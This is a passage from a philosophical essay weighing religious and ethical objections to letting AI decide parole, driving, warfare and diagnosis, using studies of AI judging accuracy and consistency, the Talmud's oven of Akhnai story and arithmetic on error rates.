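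Whether GPT-4o judged the appeal better depends on whether sympathy is a mistake. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes Posner and Saran's view that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength," because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran also noticed that GPT-4o decided much as law students did, and inferred that it was the worse judge, since students are presumably worse than professionals. This assumes that experience on the bench improves judgment, which may not hold when a judge dislikes the defendant.

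Experts can still compare answers without knowing who wrote them. In *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, Toohey (2026) reports that 16 professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers blind. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They also flagged the AI's answers as misleading or harmful far less often, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. But deciding a case is a different task from answering a student's question. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models that are now out of date, Polish judges assessed AI-written rulings for the qualifying exam of an appeals body. They found wrong panels and nonexistent provisions, and said one ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully."

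*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column, slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. These ratings measure how good the advice seems. That is a weak test, because people who could reliably recognize the best moral advice would have less need of it.

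The second premise is therefore true of driving on city streets and probably of some kinds of diagnosis. None of these experiments tests it for decisions about parole or hours of home care. A religious critic would be unwise to rely on this lack of evidence, since the next experiment could refute any objection based on it.

### The more dangerous driver

Abraham, who also dismissed Klein's preference for a human scroll checker, thinks fear of driverless cars is a phobia that people mistake for an ethical position. He notes that the Israeli army renamed its "unmanned" drones "remotely piloted" because the idea of a machine deciding on its own frightened people.

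On his account, people mainly fear that a car will work as designed and still do something immoral. In some cases people disagree about the right answer, such as whether to swerve and kill one person to save several. Human drivers would make different choices in those cases anyway, and a legislature could at least set one rule for every car. In other cases there is a right answer and the program may get it wrong, but engineers can correct the software, whereas human drivers go on making the same mistakes. He therefore thinks the only sensible question is which arrangement kills fewer people.

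Abraham exaggerates when he says that people make a thousand times as many errors. Waymo's figures imply between five and six times as many injury crashes per mile, but his argument does not depend on the larger number. In a city whose residents drive a billion miles a year on streets similar to those Waymo uses, its rates imply 3,770 injury crashes a year with human drivers and 670 with driverless cars. A law that kept people at the wheel would therefore lead to 3,100 more injury crashes a year. The head of GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, makes a similar complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

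"Phobia" is a fair word for rejecting the car as dangerous when it is safer, but it is less fair to someone who thinks a decision can wrong a person without harming her. Abraham's comparison of deaths leaves out such wrongs. That distinction hardly matters on the road, since a driver, like the airline captain with an autopilot, owes people safety and not a judgment about them. A parole board may owe a prisoner more, so the argument about cars settles very little about parole.

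Brafman's argument, as Nevins reports it, is stronger, since it would make using more consistent machines "arguably mandatory." Jewish law could support such a duty. Deuteronomy 22:8 tells a homeowner to build a parapet around his roof so that nobody falls off, and the rabbis extended the rule to other hazards. If human drivers are a hazard that people could remove, letting them keep driving seems to violate the same rule.

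Nevins also recalls a night in September 1983 when Soviet sensors wrongly reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. An officer sensed that something was wrong and looked for confirmation before passing on the alarm. A machine with a better average record than his might have passed it on at once. Anyone who claims that machines make fewer errors therefore has to count the rare disastrous ones, which take a long time to show up in the data. But this objection still depends on machines making errors, and it would no longer hold if they became better at catching false alarms too.

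### Consistency and conscience

The ban in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas* is Leo XIV's direct reply to the claim that machines would be more consistent. It rests on his premise that moral judgment requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing the other as a person.

He could have answered more simply that a consistent judge may be consistently wrong. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five AI models whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer when he can fully compensate the other party. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. Both were very consistent, but if the question has a right answer, at least one of them was nearly always wrong.

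*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) makes the same point about grading. Three AI models and three people assessed legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another more than the people did on how comprehensive the reasoning was, scoring 0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yet each model tracked the human consensus only weakly, and the researchers conclude that "reliability is not validity." The principle is good, but the people agreed so little that there was hardly a consensus for the models to track.

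Uniform judgment has its own drawback, because a single program used in every court would misjudge the same kind of person each time. Human judges have different blind spots, so a person misjudged by one may do better with another. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and AI models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were often within the range of people's answers, but the models' answers varied far less.

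None of this is an objection to a machine that is right more often than people are, so in that case Leo's argument has to rest on his own premises. Suppose an army's drones would kill 20 civilians in a campaign in which its soldiers would kill 40. Leo can explain what is especially bad about the 20 deaths, since the drones could not recognize the victims as persons, but soldiers often fail to do so too. His premises do not explain why another 20 civilians should die so that a human being makes the decisions.

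Leo's conclusion depends on the further premise that killing without moral judgment is wrong whatever it prevents. Catholics can accept this premise, since they already accept absolute prohibitions of this kind, such as the one on deliberately killing an innocent man to stop a riot. Leo would also reject the comparison, since he writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable" and wants the army not to fight at all. But the premise is much less plausible for parole or benefits. An official who wrongly refuses someone's claim harms them, and it is hard to see why an absolute rule should require accepting more of that harm.

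The objection from capacity therefore holds only in its stronger version, that a machine's output is not a moral judgment at all. Except in decisions to kill, though, this version gives the person being judged very little reason to accept the extra mistakes a human would make.

### The oven of Akhnai

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new republic in 2030 whose legislators write the laws and whose only judge is a program called Judge.AI. He argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the meaning of a law's words and leave policy to legislators, have to welcome the program once it reads texts better than human judges do. He is right if a judge's authority rests on finding the correct answer. A story in the Talmud suggests that it can rest on something else, because the rabbis in the story reject an answer that heaven tells them is correct.

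In Bava Metzia 59b, the rabbis argue over whether an oven made of separate segments, with sand between them, can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says it cannot, and the others disagree. He calls on a carob tree to prove him right, and it moves a hundred cubits. Then a stream flows backward and the walls of the study hall begin to lean. The others reply that such things prove nothing. A voice from heaven then announces that the law follows Rabbi Eliezer everywhere. Rabbi Joshua stands up and quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah explains that God gave the Torah at Sinai, with its instruction to follow the majority, so the rabbis pay no attention to heavenly voices. According to the prophet Elijah, God laughed and said that his children had defeated him.

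On the usual reading, the heavenly voice was correct, and the rabbis overruled it because the decision belonged to them. No machine will ever have a stronger claim to be right than that voice did. The story is therefore a very clear precedent for the objection from standing, which applies however accurate the machine is.

The precedent is narrower than it looks, however. The rabbis were settling a point of law. Whether a scan shows a tumor or a prisoner will commit another robbery is a question of fact, which a vote cannot settle. The story also does not require the majority to reject good advice. By Rabbi Jeremiah's reasoning, the majority has the final say, so it could choose to adopt a program's rulings. In Eruvin 13b, a heavenly voice declares that the law follows the school of Hillel, and later rabbis accept the result. Medieval commentators tried to reconcile the two passages. One suggestion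 was that the voice in the oven story spoke only to protect Rabbi Eliezer's honor, in which case the story does not show the rabbis overruling a correct oracle.

The story ends with the rabbis burning everything Eliezer had declared pure and excommunicating him, and the Talmud tells it in a discussion of how badly words can hurt people. The rabbis had legitimate authority but used it cruelly. A parole board can cite Rabbi Joshua to defend its right to decide, but that right is no comfort to a man it has wrongly kept in prison.

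### Borrowed judgment and lost skill

Most people see nothing strange in believing a doctor about a drug, but it seems stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend said so. Alison Hills (2009), who uses the meat example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, thinks the friend can pass on knowledge but not understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to judge similar cases for oneself. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell (2014) imagines an app that answers any moral question correctly. Someone who relied on it could do the right thing every time and still not be a good person, because her actions would have little connection with her own feelings and reasons.

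This is close to the religious objection from formation, and it too holds even if the app is never wrong. The best reply is David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). Suppose you must decide whether to support a war. You know that you have supported too many in the past and that a friend has a better record. Enoch thinks you should defer to her, because otherwise you put other people at greater risk for the sake of your own moral understanding. His reply applies directly to officials. A qadi may earn a reward for an honest mistake, but the man he wrongly imprisons is harmed by it and never agreed to take that risk.

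People may also defer without learning much. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), subjects read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice came with or without an argument, labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor." Subjects followed it about as readily without an argument as with one, whichever source was named. This habit is older than machines, but they make unexplained moral advice much easier to get.

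Some evidence supports the practical version of the formation objection, that people who rely on a machine lose skills they need when it fails. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, before and after the centers began using it to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

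Even if doctors do lose skill, it doesn't follow that hospitals should do without the machine. Suppose detection rises from 28 to 34 percent when the machine is running, but falls to 22 percent when doctors work without it. A hospital that runs the machine in half of its examinations then has the same detection rate as before, and one that runs it in more has a higher rate. The practical version of the objection therefore weakens as machines become more reliable, though this average understates the harm of a fault that stopped every hospital's system on the same day. Hospitals could keep doctors in practice by having them work without the machine one day a week, but would miss some growths on those days.

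### Reasons and a hearing

The objection from accountability still holds but becomes easier to meet, because an official can answer more readily for a program that rarely goes wrong. Posner points out that the official may struggle to give the program's real reasons, since an AI model produces plausible legal arguments but it is unclear whether those arguments determined its decision. He thinks the same gap exists between judges' published opinions and how they really decide, so it gives human judges no clear advantage.

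When a case could go either way, Posner still wants a person to decide it: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This is odd, because religious traditions that accept drawing lots accept chance in exactly the cases that judgment can't settle. He may mean that people will disagree about whether the case was really a tie, and that a human judge can take part in that argument.

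The objection from attention holds up better, at least where someone's liberty or health is at stake. A prisoner can want both the right decision and somebody to listen to him, and he can get the right decision without being heard. A state could try to provide both by letting a program decide and sending an official to hear him out and explain the result. If the official could change nothing, though, most prisoners would find the visit insulting. A real hearing has to be able to affect the outcome, and an official with that power will sometimes replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

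### The price of keeping a human

Suppose that 1,000 prisoners could all safely go home. A parole board that hears each of them would wrongly keep 100 in prison for another year, while a program would wrongly keep 60. Suppose also that the board and the program would release equally many dangerous prisoners from another group. Insisting on the board would then add 40 years of unnecessary imprisonment in total. That is an average of about 15 days for each of the 1,000 prisoners, who do not know beforehand which of them will be wrongly kept.

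Many prisoners might accept an average of 15 extra days in prison in return for a hearing. If the board wrongly kept 300, the average would be about 88 extra days, and far fewer would accept it. If the mistake meant death instead of a year in prison, almost nobody would accept an extra 4 percent chance of it to have a doctor decide.

Accepting some errors for the sake of another value can be rational. Courts exclude confessions that the police beat out of suspects, even when other evidence shows that a confession was true, and some guilty people go free as a result. But on Enoch's argument, a prisoner should lose nothing for the sake of the board's moral growth. The extra errors have to benefit the people who risk suffering them, and a reasonable limit is what those people would accept for themselves. Since 40 of them will each lose a whole year, the state should ask prisoners beforehand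 which arrangement they want, if it can. A believer who thinks that God forbids the delegation will not accept this limit, but she should admit that other people are harmed by her obedience.

Appeals can greatly reduce the extra time prisoners wrongly serve under a strict rule that a person must make every decision. If a second board hears everyone the first one refuses, and also errs in one case in ten, only 10 of the 1,000 stay in prison wrongly. Running the same program again would still wrongly refuse all 60. If the program goes first and a board hears everyone it refuses, the number falls to 6. The rule would then add four years in prison across the 1,000 prisoners, or about a day and a half each. The true figure would probably be higher, because a second board reads the same file and tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. Each extra hearing also gives dangerous prisoners another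 chance of release.

Delay could easily do more harm than error. If a board takes three months to reach a case that a program would decide overnight, every prisoner who should go home loses three months, about six times the 15 days. A state that insists on human judges therefore has to hire enough of them to avoid such delays.
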